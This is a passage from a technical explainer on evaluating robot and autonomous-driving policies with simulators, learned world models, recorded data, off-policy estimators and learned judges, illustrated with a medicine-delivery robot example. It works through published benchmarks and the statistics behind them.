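The same test may be worthless to someone with different beliefs, because the result would not change their decision. If the pharmacy already believed the policy was 99% likely to be fit, it should deploy the policy even after a failed test. If it believed the chance was 30%, it should not deploy the policy even after a pass.

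Such a test could consist of eleven deliveries with at most one failure allowed, if fit policies succeed 95% of the time and unfit ones 75%. It is then worth 45, or about 4 per delivery. With twenty-two deliveries and at most two failures allowed, about 91% of fit policies and 6% of unfit ones pass, which raises the value to 58. The extra eleven deliveries therefore add 13, or about 1.2 each. If a delivery costs 2, including the pharmacist's time, the shorter test is worth running but the extension is not.

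Repeating the eleven-delivery test after a failure would not help either. Even if the policy passed the second time, the chance that it is fit would be only 57%, which is still too low to deploy it.

All of this assumes that someone measures the true outcome. The pharmacy could save money by using patients' star ratings instead of opening the boxes, but the ratings don't reveal spoiled medicine. If 60% of unfit policies passed as a result, the value of the test would fall from 45 to 0.63 × 100 − 0.18 × 300 = 9. The pharmacy should therefore pay up to 36 more to have a pharmacist open the boxes.

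## Can a simulator or a learned world model replace real trials?

A simulated trial needs no operator, pharmacist or medicine, so an engineer can run thousands overnight. Simulated trials can replace real ones only if the simulated robot succeeds and fails where the real one would. The two main ways to simulate the robot's world are physics simulators and learned world models. A physics simulator calculates how objects move from the laws of mechanics, then draws what the robot's cameras would see. A learned world model is a neural network, trained on recordings of real robots, that generates the camera video directly from the robot's actions.

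### Matching a physics simulator to a real scene

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) took policies trained on real recordings and tested them in SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes modelled on real test setups for two common robot arms. They wanted the scenes to be realistic enough that policies that do better in reality would also do better in simulation, but they did not try to copy each real scene exactly.

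To build a scene, they collect 3D models of the robot and the objects, scale them to their real size, and estimate masses and friction from the materials. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they send it the commands from a recorded real run and measure how far its gripper strays from the recorded path. A search procedure then adjusts the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimize this difference. With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper missed a drink can that the real one had picked up, but it picked up the can with the adjusted settings.

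Li and colleagues match the simulator's appearance to the real scene last. They erase the robot and the objects from a photograph of the scene, use the result as a background, and colour the simulated arm and objects to match real images. They then run the policy in a closed loop, in which the policy acts on each simulated image and the simulator calculates the consequences and draws the next one.

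They compare the simulated and real rankings with a measure that gives more weight to a ranking mistake when the policies' real performance differs more. For each policy, they find the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these gaps over all policies. In the earlier pharmacy example, the phone survey swapped policies A and B, which deliver 90% and 80% of medicines intact. A and B each have a gap of 10 percentage points and the other two policies have none, so the average is 5 points. If A were only 1 point better than B, the same swap would give an average of 0.5 points, but the rank correlation would still be 0.8.

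Across six policies and three kinds of task, this average was 5.6 points, and the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92. The simulator also predicted some specific weaknesses. Unfamiliar patterned tabletops lowered the success rates of two policies by an average of 25 points in reality and 24 in simulation, while plain colours lowered them by 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation.

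Matching only part of the simulator's appearance to the real scene can make its ranking of policies worse. On the drawer-opening and drawer-closing tasks, matching the background, the drawer and the arm cut the average gap between simulated and real success rates from 27 to 14 points. When Li and colleagues matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, the gap was still 25 points and the ranking was worse than with no matching. They suspect that the inconsistent appearance disrupted the policies. Changing the objects' mass and friction within plausible limits shifted success rates by up to 15 points but left the ranking mostly unchanged.

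These scenes contain mostly rigid objects, which are easier to simulate than cloth or liquids. The photographed background works only with a fixed camera, so this method would not suit a robot that drives along a pavement.

### Testing a policy inside a world model

A learned world model can start from a few camera images, without 3D models. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general video generator and trained it on DROID, a large collection of real robot-arm recordings.

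Each test of a policy starts from the first images of a real trial, taken by two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The policy receives these images and a written instruction, and proposes its next movements. A program calculates where those movements would take the arm, and the world model generates the next images to match. The policy responds to these new images, and the cycle repeats for 30 seconds of simulated time. A learned judge, which is another trained model, then examines one frame per second and scores the run from 0 to 5. The world model never receives the instruction, so the wording can't bias the generated images toward the requested result.

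Each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. One remedy is to train the model on its own earlier output so it learns to continue from imperfect images. Jeon and colleagues found that the resulting video looked plausible but followed the robot's actions less faithfully. The gripper may be slightly out of place in a generated scene, and if training combines that scene with the recorded action and result, the model learns a false connection between movement and effect. Their method limits this by correcting the model's output only one step at a time and regularly mixing in recorded images.

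### Why realistic video is not enough

Assessment in simulation depends on whether a simulated run ends in the same success or failure as the real run would have. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) call this outcome preservation in *No Free Checker*. If the simulated video shows a success where the robot would have failed, the policy looks better than it is.

A learned world model can produce realistic video and still predict the wrong outcome, because the outcome may depend on a few millimetres between the gripper and the object. Common measures of video quality compare whole images, and most of each image shows the table, the walls and the arm. A model can therefore score well even if it mispredicts whether the gripper is holding the object.

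Developers often measure a world model's quality by replay, feeding it recorded actions and comparing the generated video with the original. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), which presents a world model for two-armed robots, points out that good replay does not make a world model a good simulator for policies. During replay, the actions stay the same even when the generated images are wrong, but in a closed loop the policy reacts to a wrong image, and its next action may change the outcome of the run.

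Some outcomes never appear on camera. A world model could generate a perfect video of the medicine robot's trip without showing whether the medicine had become too warm. Engineers could add a temperature calculation to a physics simulator, but they would first have to realise that temperature matters.

This suggests judging a world model by the decisions people make with it. If the pharmacy uses one to choose a policy, the relevant error is the regret of that choice. Blurred walls do no harm if they don't change the choice. But this test requires the policies' true outcomes, and the world model was supposed to save people from collecting those. It also covers only the decisions that someone has tested. Measures of video quality take much less work, so they remain useful for finding faults during development.

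### How closely simulated results match real ones

Jeon and colleagues tested their world model against the RoboArena leaderboard, which ranks policies by blind comparisons on real robots. They ran eight of the leaderboard's policies in the model from the starting images of real trials, for a total of 4,186 rollouts. The simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard's scores and a rank correlation of 0.970. The two rankings were almost the same, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.976.

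The whole evaluation took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about 86 seconds for each 30-second rollout. A world model of this kind saves robot and operator time and can run many rollouts in parallel, but each rollout takes longer than a real trial of the same length. The leaderboard ranks policies against each other, so agreement with it can't establish what share of tasks any of them would complete.

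They then edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines, operating rooms and other places where testing is difficult. The simulated scores still correlated strongly with the leaderboard (this time a Pearson correlation of 0.970). But the leaderboard comes from ordinary surroundings, and nobody tested the robots in the places shown in the edited images. The result shows that the new scenery hardly changed the simulated scores, which would also happen if the world model failed to simulate the difficulties of working in those places.

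The evaluation of Gemini robot policies with Google's Veo video model ranked eight variants accurately but underestimated their success. According to Wan and colleagues, human judges scored the generated rollouts in normal conditions, unfamiliar conditions, and conditions chosen to expose dangerous behaviour. This avoids the errors of a learned judge, but someone has to watch every video.

*GE-Sim 2.0* also compares individual runs. A policy attempted six tasks, such as folding towels and pouring water, 20 times each on a real robot, then repeated the attempts in the world model under matched conditions. Overall, the simulated success rate was within one percentage point of the real one, but only 81% of individual runs had the same outcome.

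Both figures can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the real robot succeeds in 50 of 100 runs. If the simulator turns 10 of these successes into failures and 10 of the failures into successes, its success rate is also 50%, although 20 runs ended differently. The errors may not cancel for the next policy. Part of the agreement on individual runs came from predicting the arm's actual joint positions, which can differ from the commanded ones when the arm pushes against something. Without these predictions, agreement fell to 74%.

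The learned judge in that study also made errors. It classified success or failure correctly in 87% of real videos and 79% of generated ones, and faults in the generated videos probably explain much of that eight-point drop.

The evidence is weakest for new kinds of policy. The comparison of individual runs used a single family of policies, and the eight leaderboard policies all used the type of robot setup that the world model was trained on. A policy that pushes objects instead of gripping them, for example, would produce contacts that may be rare in the training data.

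An error in a simulator can affect one policy far more than another, so an accurate ranking of old policies does not guarantee an accurate score for a new one. Li and colleagues found an example in a physics simulation of an arm picking up a can. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of corrected colours. Another policy, RT-1-X, was much less sensitive to the arm's colour, although it had learned from the same collection of recordings. The same difference appeared outside simulation. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's.

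### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

If the simulator's error depends on the policy, the pharmacy has to measure that error for each policy it wants to approve. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SureSim. It estimates a policy's average real score, with a confidence interval, from many simulated trials and a few real ones.

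The evaluator draws situations at random from those in which the robot will work, recreates each one in the simulator and runs the policy there. They also run the policy for real in n of these situations, again chosen at random. Each of these n situations then has a real score Y and a simulated score f. The other N situations have only a simulated score. In the simplest version, the estimate is

average of f over the N simulations + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

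The second term corrects the simulator's average error. If the simulator overestimates by 20 points on average, the first term is expected to be 20 points too high, and the second is expected to subtract those 20 points. The expected value of the sum is therefore the true average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

In one experiment, Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned only to pick up a toy tomato and put it on a plate, and tested how well it handled other objects. They scored it from 0 to 1, with partial credit, on 60 objects in both reality and simulation and on 700 more in simulation only. The averages over 100 random selections of the 60 objects were as follows.

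real score on the 60 objects: 0.246

simulated score on the same objects: 0.188

simulated score on the 700 other objects: 0.174

The simulator's scores for the policy were too low by 0.246 − 0.188 = 0.058, so the corrected estimate is 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232. The recommended version averages all 760 simulated scores in the first term, which gives 0.233. Each object's real score was the average of five attempts, so the 60 pairs required 300 real runs.

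The corrected estimate is close to the plain average of the real scores, 0.246, but is more precise. The variance of the real scores was 0.104, so the standard error of their average is √(0.104/60) = 0.042. The variance of the differences Y − f was only 0.054, so the standard error of the correction is √(0.054/60) = 0.030. The simulations add little uncertainty because there are 700 of them.

The average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 with real trials alone to 0.16. Because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, real trials alone would need about 82 objects to match this (60 × (0.187/0.16)²). Using 60 objects instead of 82 saves 27%, consistent with the reported saving of over 25%.

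The method assumes all the situations come from the same distribution. In another experiment, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the additional ones, which came from a different collection. The corrected estimate was therefore about 0.777, while the real average was 0.825. Although the paired trials can correct the simulator's errors, they can't correct for additional objects that are harder than those in the real trials.

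They also cannot correct for a poor proxy. If the pharmacy used star ratings as the real scores, SureSim would give a precise estimate of the average star rating.

### How correlation limits the saving

How many real trials a simulator can save depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated scores in the same situations. To find the best possible saving, multiply the simulated scores in both terms by a weight w. With unlimited simulations, the first term has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

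(σ_Y² + w²σ_f² − 2wρσ_Yσ_f)/n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. This is smallest when w = ρσ_Y/σ_f, and it then equals

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n

The estimate from n real trials alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so matching the precision of n paired trials takes n/(1 − ρ²) unpaired ones. Pairing can therefore reduce the number of real trials by at most a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.59, this is 35%, so 65 paired trials can replace 100 unpaired ones. Halving the number of trials requires a correlation of 0.71, and reducing it by 90% requires 0.95.

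SureSim uses a weight of 1, so its own limit is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the differences to the variance of the real scores. The table shows this limit for four experiments. Three used π0, a general-purpose robot policy that Badithela and colleagues trained further on seven objects. In the last one, a second simulator setting replaced the real world.

| Experiment | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Limit on saving | Reported saving |
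|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 48% | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 35% | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none | none |
| π0, simulator as "reality" | 0.97 | 0.116 | 0.006 | 95% | – |

For π0 with four starting positions, the reported saving was just over 20%, compared with a limit of 35%. A better weight would not have helped, because a weight of 1 already gave almost the same limit as the best weight. More simulations would not have helped much either, because the interval had nearly stopped narrowing after the first 500 of the 2,100 simulations.

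The difference probably comes mostly from how the two savings are defined. The 35% compares variances, while the reported figure compares the widths of confidence intervals that are guaranteed to be valid even for small samples. This guarantee requires allowing for extreme values that could occur but have not appeared yet. Real scores lie between 0 and 1, but the differences can lie between −1 and 1, so the corrected estimate needs a larger allowance. Badithela and colleagues also tested a method without this guarantee and found that its intervals could miss the true average more often as they added simulations.

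In the third row of the table, using the simulator makes the estimate less precise. Leaving out the hardest starting position raised π0's average real score to 0.983, which left little variation to predict, and the simulator did not predict it. The differences between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores, so the corrected estimate would need about twice as many real trials as the plain average to be equally precise.

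The pharmacy could have the same problem, because its standard is 98%. Suppose the robot fails on 2% of deliveries and the simulator also predicts failure on 2%. If the predicted failures are unrelated to the real ones, the simulator is still right on 96% of deliveries, but the correlation is zero and it saves nothing. If it predicts half of the real failures, it is right on 98% of deliveries, the correlation is 0.49 and the largest possible saving is 24%. A simulator that is right on only 81% of runs could save up to 38% if the real and simulated success rates were both 50%.

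Chance also limits the correlation, because a robot may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from what looks like the same starting position. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the policy the same random seed in reality and in simulation. They also averaged 20 simulated runs, with slightly different starting positions, for each real run.

An evaluator can check whether a simulator is worth using before running thousands of simulations. After a modest number of paired trials, they compare the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores with the variance of the real scores. If the differences don't vary less, more simulations won't make SureSim's estimate better than the plain average of the real trials. This check doesn't work for very rare harms, because the paired trials will almost certainly include none.

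## Can recorded data replace letting the policy act?

Unlike a simulator, which has to compute the consequences of every action, a recording already contains them, but only for the actions that someone took. Developers of automated cars have large archives of human driving, and many test their planners on them. They give the planner the recorded traffic or camera images from one moment, have it plan a path for the next few seconds, and score that path. In this method, called open-loop evaluation, the recording then continues as the human drove, whatever the planner proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner's own actions determine where the car is when it next has to plan.

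### Distance from the human driver's path

The simplest open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. It needs no simulator and no definition of good driving, but a planner can score well and still drive badly.

One reason is that small errors compound. Suppose planner A drifts 2 cm sideways every half-second. It was trained only on cars in the middle of their lane, so it has not learned to steer back there, and its existing error grows by 10% at each step. Planner B drifts 10 cm every half-second but also corrects half of its existing error. An open-loop test puts both planners back on the human's path before each step, so A is off by 2 cm and B by 10 cm. In a closed loop, where each planner continues from its own last position, A is 15 cm off after three seconds, 1.1 metres after ten and almost 9 metres after twenty, while B never strays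 more than 20 cm.

Other road users in a recording also don't react to the policy. *NuPlan* (2021) gives the example of an overtaking car that has to decide whether to continue or return to its lane. The right choice depends on what the other drivers do next, but the recording shows only how they responded to the human driver.

Finally, several paths may be equally good. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle 1 metre to the left of its centre and the other half 1 metre to the right. A planner that drives straight into the obstacle is always 1 metre from the human's path. A planner that always passes on the left is either 0 or 2 metres away, averaging 1 metre as well. If the score uses squared distances, the planner that hits the obstacle scores better. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that two paths can be equally far from the human's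 although one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking.

### Good forecasts, bad driving

nuPlan is a collection of about 1,300 hours of real driving with a simulator built around it, so researchers can test the same planner in both ways. In the closed-loop test, the planner controls a car for 15 seconds while the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to it according to a simple rule. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared several planners, with scores from 0 to 100. The closed-loop scores below are from the version with reacting traffic.

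| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

The planners that best predicted the human's path generally drove worst. For these six, the rank correlation between the prediction (open-loop) and driving scores is −0.77. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it receives no information about other road users, only the centre line of its route and the car's recent motion. IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, drove better than all the learned planners. In one scene, IDM stayed on the road but chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score, while PDM-Open chose the human's lane and then accumulated errors until it left the road.

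Dauner and colleagues also combined the two approaches. Their hybrid planner keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and uses a learned model to adjust the rest. The simulated car's controller uses only those first two seconds before the planner produces a new path, so the closed-loop score stayed at 92. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, entirely because of changes to the part of the path that the car never drove.

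The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that the reacting cars follow a rule similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This probably matters little here, because IDM scored 76 and PDM-Closed 93 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. More seriously, PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's score. The planners also received the exact positions of everything around them, so the test does not cover perception errors.

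Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and built a planner that cannot see the road. Its only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command. On nuScenes, another collection of real driving, its path was on average 0.35 metres from the human's over the next three seconds. Two well-known planners that use cameras, UniAD and VAD, were off by 0.46 and 0.37 metres. The planner without cameras had the same collision rate as UniAD, 0.37%.

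This is possible because the human drove straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so continuing the current motion is usually right. The planners with cameras seem to rely on this too. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its paths became wildly impractical. Measuring how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road did expose some of the problem. The rate was 2.93% for the blind planner and 1.59% for UniAD.

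### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, still uses recordings but no longer measures the distance from the human's path. It moves the car along the planned path for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and checks what happens. The score for one scene is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC (no collision) is 1 if the planner causes no collision and 0 or ½ if it does. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 otherwise. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time margin to a collision. C (comfort) is 1 if the ride is comfortable, and EP (ego progress) measures progress along the route on a scale from 0 to 1.

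A planner that passes every check and makes 80% progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92. If it gets too close to another car, the score drops to (0 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.5. If it drives off the road, the score is 0, because NC and DAC multiply everything else. Good progress therefore can't make up for leaving the road, although it could in the driving rewards that added up their terms.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, present a planner that estimates, for each path it considers, the risk of hitting each nearby road user at each moment. In 12,146 test scenes it had only 61 collisions. Its average scores were 99.5% for NC, 99.0% for DAC, 97.2% for TTC, 100% for comfort and 84.3% for progress. Putting these averages into the formula gives

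0.995 × 0.990 × (5 × 0.972 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 0.843)/12 = 0.909

or 90.9 out of 100. The published score is 91.6, because NAVSIM scores each scene separately and then takes the average. A car that collides probably also fails the time-to-collision check, but a scene score can't fall below 0. Multiplying the averages counts such a scene twice.

The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8. They lose almost all of the missing points on progress, where they average 87.5%.

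### Does the NAVSIM score predict closed-loop driving?

Bench2Drive tests planners in a closed loop on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other cars react to the planner. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A planner that finishes the route but hits one car and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

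Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how well open-loop scores predict the closed-loop score in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They collected published results for planners tested on both benchmarks, and eight planners had complete results. Ranks are in brackets.

| Planner | No collision | Progress | NAVSIM score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 (1) | 83.02 (2) |
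| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 (2) | 89.15 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 (3) | 66.77 (5) |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 (4) | 76.15 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 (5) | 73.86 (4) |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 (6) | 61.71 (6) |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 (7) | 59.95 (7) |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 (8) | 45.81 (8) |

SafeDrive's two ranks differ by 2, those of four other planners by 1, and the rest not at all. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, so the rank correlation is

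ρ = 1 − 6 × 8/(8 × 63) = 0.90

Progress alone has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and the collision term alone has only 0.45. The collision scores are all between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguish the planners.

Distance from the human's path predicts much less. For seven planners whose path errors and driving scores appear in *Hydra-NeXt* (2025), Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values they list give −0.14. A reliable measure would give a correlation close to −1, because smaller errors would go with higher driving scores. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-worst driving score. Without the one planner that came last on both measures, the correlation is +0.37, which means larger errors tend to go with higher driving scores.

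### Why SafeDrive falls in the ranking

Wang and colleagues say SafeDrive fell from third place to fifth because it drives cautiously. It has the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Caution lowers a NAVSIM score only slightly, because each percentage point of lost progress takes off only about 0.4 points. In a closed loop, a car that waits for a large gap in traffic may block the road or run out of time, and Bench2Drive can also multiply the car's score by 0.70 for driving too slowly.

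This explanation is plausible, but the published figures do not support it well. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it. Bench2Drive also has two versions of its rules. One penalizes slow driving, while the other reports speed separately and has more generous time limits. Wang and colleagues state that their comparison uses the second version, in which slow driving does not directly lower the driving score.

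The fall may instead be partly due to a difference in scoring. Kim and colleagues say their driving score includes the slow-driving penalty, but the scores they quote for rival planners seem to come from the version without it. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.86 without the penalty but 65.89 with it, just below SafeDrive's 66.77. If SafeDrive's score does include the penalty, Hydra-NeXt overtook it only because Hydra-NeXt was scored without the penalty.

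Kim and colleagues also trained SafeDrive separately for each benchmark. The NAVSIM version uses three cameras and plans four seconds ahead, while the Bench2Drive version uses four cameras and plans three seconds ahead. The two scores therefore come from different policies built with the same method.

### How much eight planners can show

With only eight planners, the correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The interval for the collision term is about −0.4 to 0.9, so these data can't establish that progress is the better predictor. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.90 both when multiplying NC, DAC and EP and when adding DAC and EP, but eight planners are too few to show which formula is best.

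The correlation also depends on including some weak planners. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, the squared rank differences still add up to 8, but the correlation is only 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. A developer choosing between good planners would care most about these five. Chance also affects their order, because the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt are only 2.3 points apart.

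The closed-loop reference, CARLA, is itself a simulator with artificial streets and software-controlled traffic, and the study includes no driving on real roads. Both benchmarks also multiply their scores by penalties for collisions, so their results may agree partly because they define good driving in similar ways. A NAVSIM score can help a developer decide which planners to test further, but it does not show that any of them is safe enough for a real street.

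### Two-stage pseudo-simulation

Every NAVSIM test starts where the human driver was, so it can't show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second stage that starts from slightly different positions.

Before testing any planner, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and generate camera images from positions around the point that the human reached after four seconds. These positions are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on either side, and 5 metres apart along the road. In the first stage, the planner plans from the original recording, which gives a score s₁ and an end point. In the second, it plans again from each prepared position and receives a score for each. The second-stage score s₂ is a weighted average in which a position at distance d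 from the planner's end point has the weight

w = exp(−d²/(2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

and the final score is s₁ × s₂.

Suppose a planner scores 0.95 in the first stage and ends 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 metres from three prepared positions. Their weights are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.09, or 53%, 41% and 6% of the total. If the planner scores 0.9 and 0.8 from the two nearer positions and 0 from the third because it drives off the road, then s₂ is 0.81 and the final score is 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.77. The failure at the third position lowers the score only slightly because the planner was unlikely to end up there. Since the shares always add up to 100%, a planner that ends far from every prepared position is still judged mainly from the nearest one, which may be much easier than its actual situation.

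Cao and colleagues compared these scores with closed-loop nuPlan scores for 83 planners. The Pearson correlation was 0.89, up from 0.83 for a single stage. The method called each planner about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 in closed-loop simulation, and the calls can run in parallel. With only about three prepared positions per scene, the correlation was still above 0.85.

The weighting and the way of combining the stages were chosen partly because they gave high correlations on the same planners, so the agreement may be somewhat lower for new ones. The planners in this comparison also received exact positions instead of camera images, but a separate test suggests that the generated images are good enough. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images from the same positions, but only 44.2 on generated images from the shifted positions. Most of the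 drop therefore seems to come from the planner's difficulty in recovering from those shifts, not from poor images.

Planners that ignore their surroundings score poorly in the second stage. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, a planner that uses only the car's own motion and a driving command scored 14.1, while the best planner that relies on sensors scored 54.5. But Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads. Their scoring ignores any rule violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for going round an obstacle, but it may also leave bad driving unpenalised.

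### Reweighting another policy's runs

The driving benchmarks score short plans. Off-policy evaluation instead uses complete runs of an old policy to estimate the expected return of a new one. The best-known method, importance weighting, gives more weight to runs that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

Let μ be the old policy and π the new one. Under π, the probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by π(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a) for every step. Under μ it is the same product with μ(a | s) in place of π(a | s). Dividing one by the other cancels everything except the policies, which leaves the weight

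w = [π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂)/μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The average of w × G over the recorded runs is an unbiased estimate of J(π), where G is the return of each run. The method doesn't require the transition probabilities, so it avoids the errors of a simulator.

Suppose the medicine robot's old policy took the park route on 80% of trips and the high street on 20%, while a new policy would do the reverse. A pharmacist checked the boxes from 100 trips under the old policy and found them intact on 40 of the 80 park trips and 19 of the 20 high-street trips. Each park trip gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each high-street trip gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The new policy's estimated success rate is (40 × 0.25 + 19 × 4)/100 = 86%, compared with 59% for the old policy.

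This works because each trip contains a single decision. With more decisions, the weights multiply. Suppose the old policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses A 75% of the time. Each A multiplies the weight by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each B by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A trip with twenty decisions, all of them A, has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The old policy produces such a trip about once in a million twenty-decision trips, so most datasets contain none, and a single one would dominate the estimate.

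The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is (0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 0.5²)²⁰ = 1.25²⁰, or about 87. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded runs by this figure gives the number of runs of the new policy that would be equally informative. A thousand recorded trips are therefore about as informative as 12 trips under the new policy. A robot makes far more than twenty decisions on a trip, which would reduce that number further.

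The old policy must also have tried every action that the new one might take. If the old robot never used the side street, we cannot learn what happens there by reweighting its data. And the method needs the probability of each recorded action, which a log of human driving does not contain.

Even with perfect weights, the method needs the return G of every run, and G is missing for any run where nobody checked the medicine. If a pharmacist opens a box only after a complaint, the checked trips are not a fair sample of all trips, and weights based only on the policies don't correct for this.

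### Learning from successes and time-outs

Many robot recordings contain no reward information except whether the robot completed the task before time ran out. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to estimate how close a policy is to success at each moment of a run. The method extracts more information from runs the policy has already made, but it can't replace letting the policy act, because the recordings have to come from the policy under assessment.

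A robot that drops a bowl, picks it up again and runs out of time just before reaching the plate gets the same time-out label as one that never found the bowl. Treating both as complete failures makes a policy that retries after mistakes look worse than it is.

The method gives each state s a value V(s) between −1 (the task is complete) and 1 (success will never come), according to

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{l(s), V(s′)}

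where s′ is the next state and l(s) is −1 if the task is complete and 1 if it isn't. A state k steps before success then has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is −0.81 ten steps before success and 0.27 a hundred steps before.

Wang and colleagues first calculate these values for the successful runs. They then train on all the runs, replacing l(s) with the first-stage values. If time runs out while a robot is holding the bowl, and successful robots in a similar position needed about 40 more steps, the state gets a value of about −0.34 instead of 1. Earlier states in the same run also improve, because each state's value depends on that of the next state.

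They tested this on two simulated tasks, picking up a bowl and fitting a square nut over a peg, and on a real robot arm that a person steered by remote control to fold a cloth. One measure was how often the method correctly classified success as within reach during the final stretch of a successful run. It scored highest on all three tasks, and its score on cloth folding was more than twice that of the next-best method. The other measure was how often it classified success as out of reach during a run that timed out. On this measure it generally scored lowest, though by a small margin.

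Some of these apparent errors may be correct, since a run that timed out was not necessarily hopeless. But the method can also mistake a hopeless state for a promising one that looks similar, especially when the camera images contain few visual cues. This error is more dangerous for an assessor because it makes a policy look better than it is. The method recognised approaching success much less often on the peg task than on the bowl task. In the peg task, the policy had never learned to recover from dropping the nut, and good and bad attempts often looked the same until something went wrong.

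The labels also limit the result. In the cloth-folding task, people sometimes gave different labels to final states that looked alike. If the labels record only whether the medicine robot arrived at the door, the method cannot learn anything about the medicine from them.

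## Can a learned judge replace the missing reward?

Someone usually has to watch a recorded run to give it a label such as "success" or "timed out". A learned judge can instead score thousands of runs that nobody has time to watch. Engineers often treat its scores as the true outcomes. Whether engineers should do so depends on what the scores measure and how often the scores are wrong for the policy they are assessing.

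### What a judge receives and returns

Most recent judges are vision-language models, neural networks that process both images and text. A judge receives a description of the task and a record of the run. The description is usually a written instruction, but *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists goal images, demonstrations and formal conditions. An instruction is easy to write but can omit physical details that an image would show.

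The record may be one image, a pair of images or a video. A single image is quick to process but can be ambiguous. For example, an empty medicine box may mean that the patient took the medicine or that the pharmacy never filled the box. A video of the whole run would show which happened, but it is complete only when the run ends.

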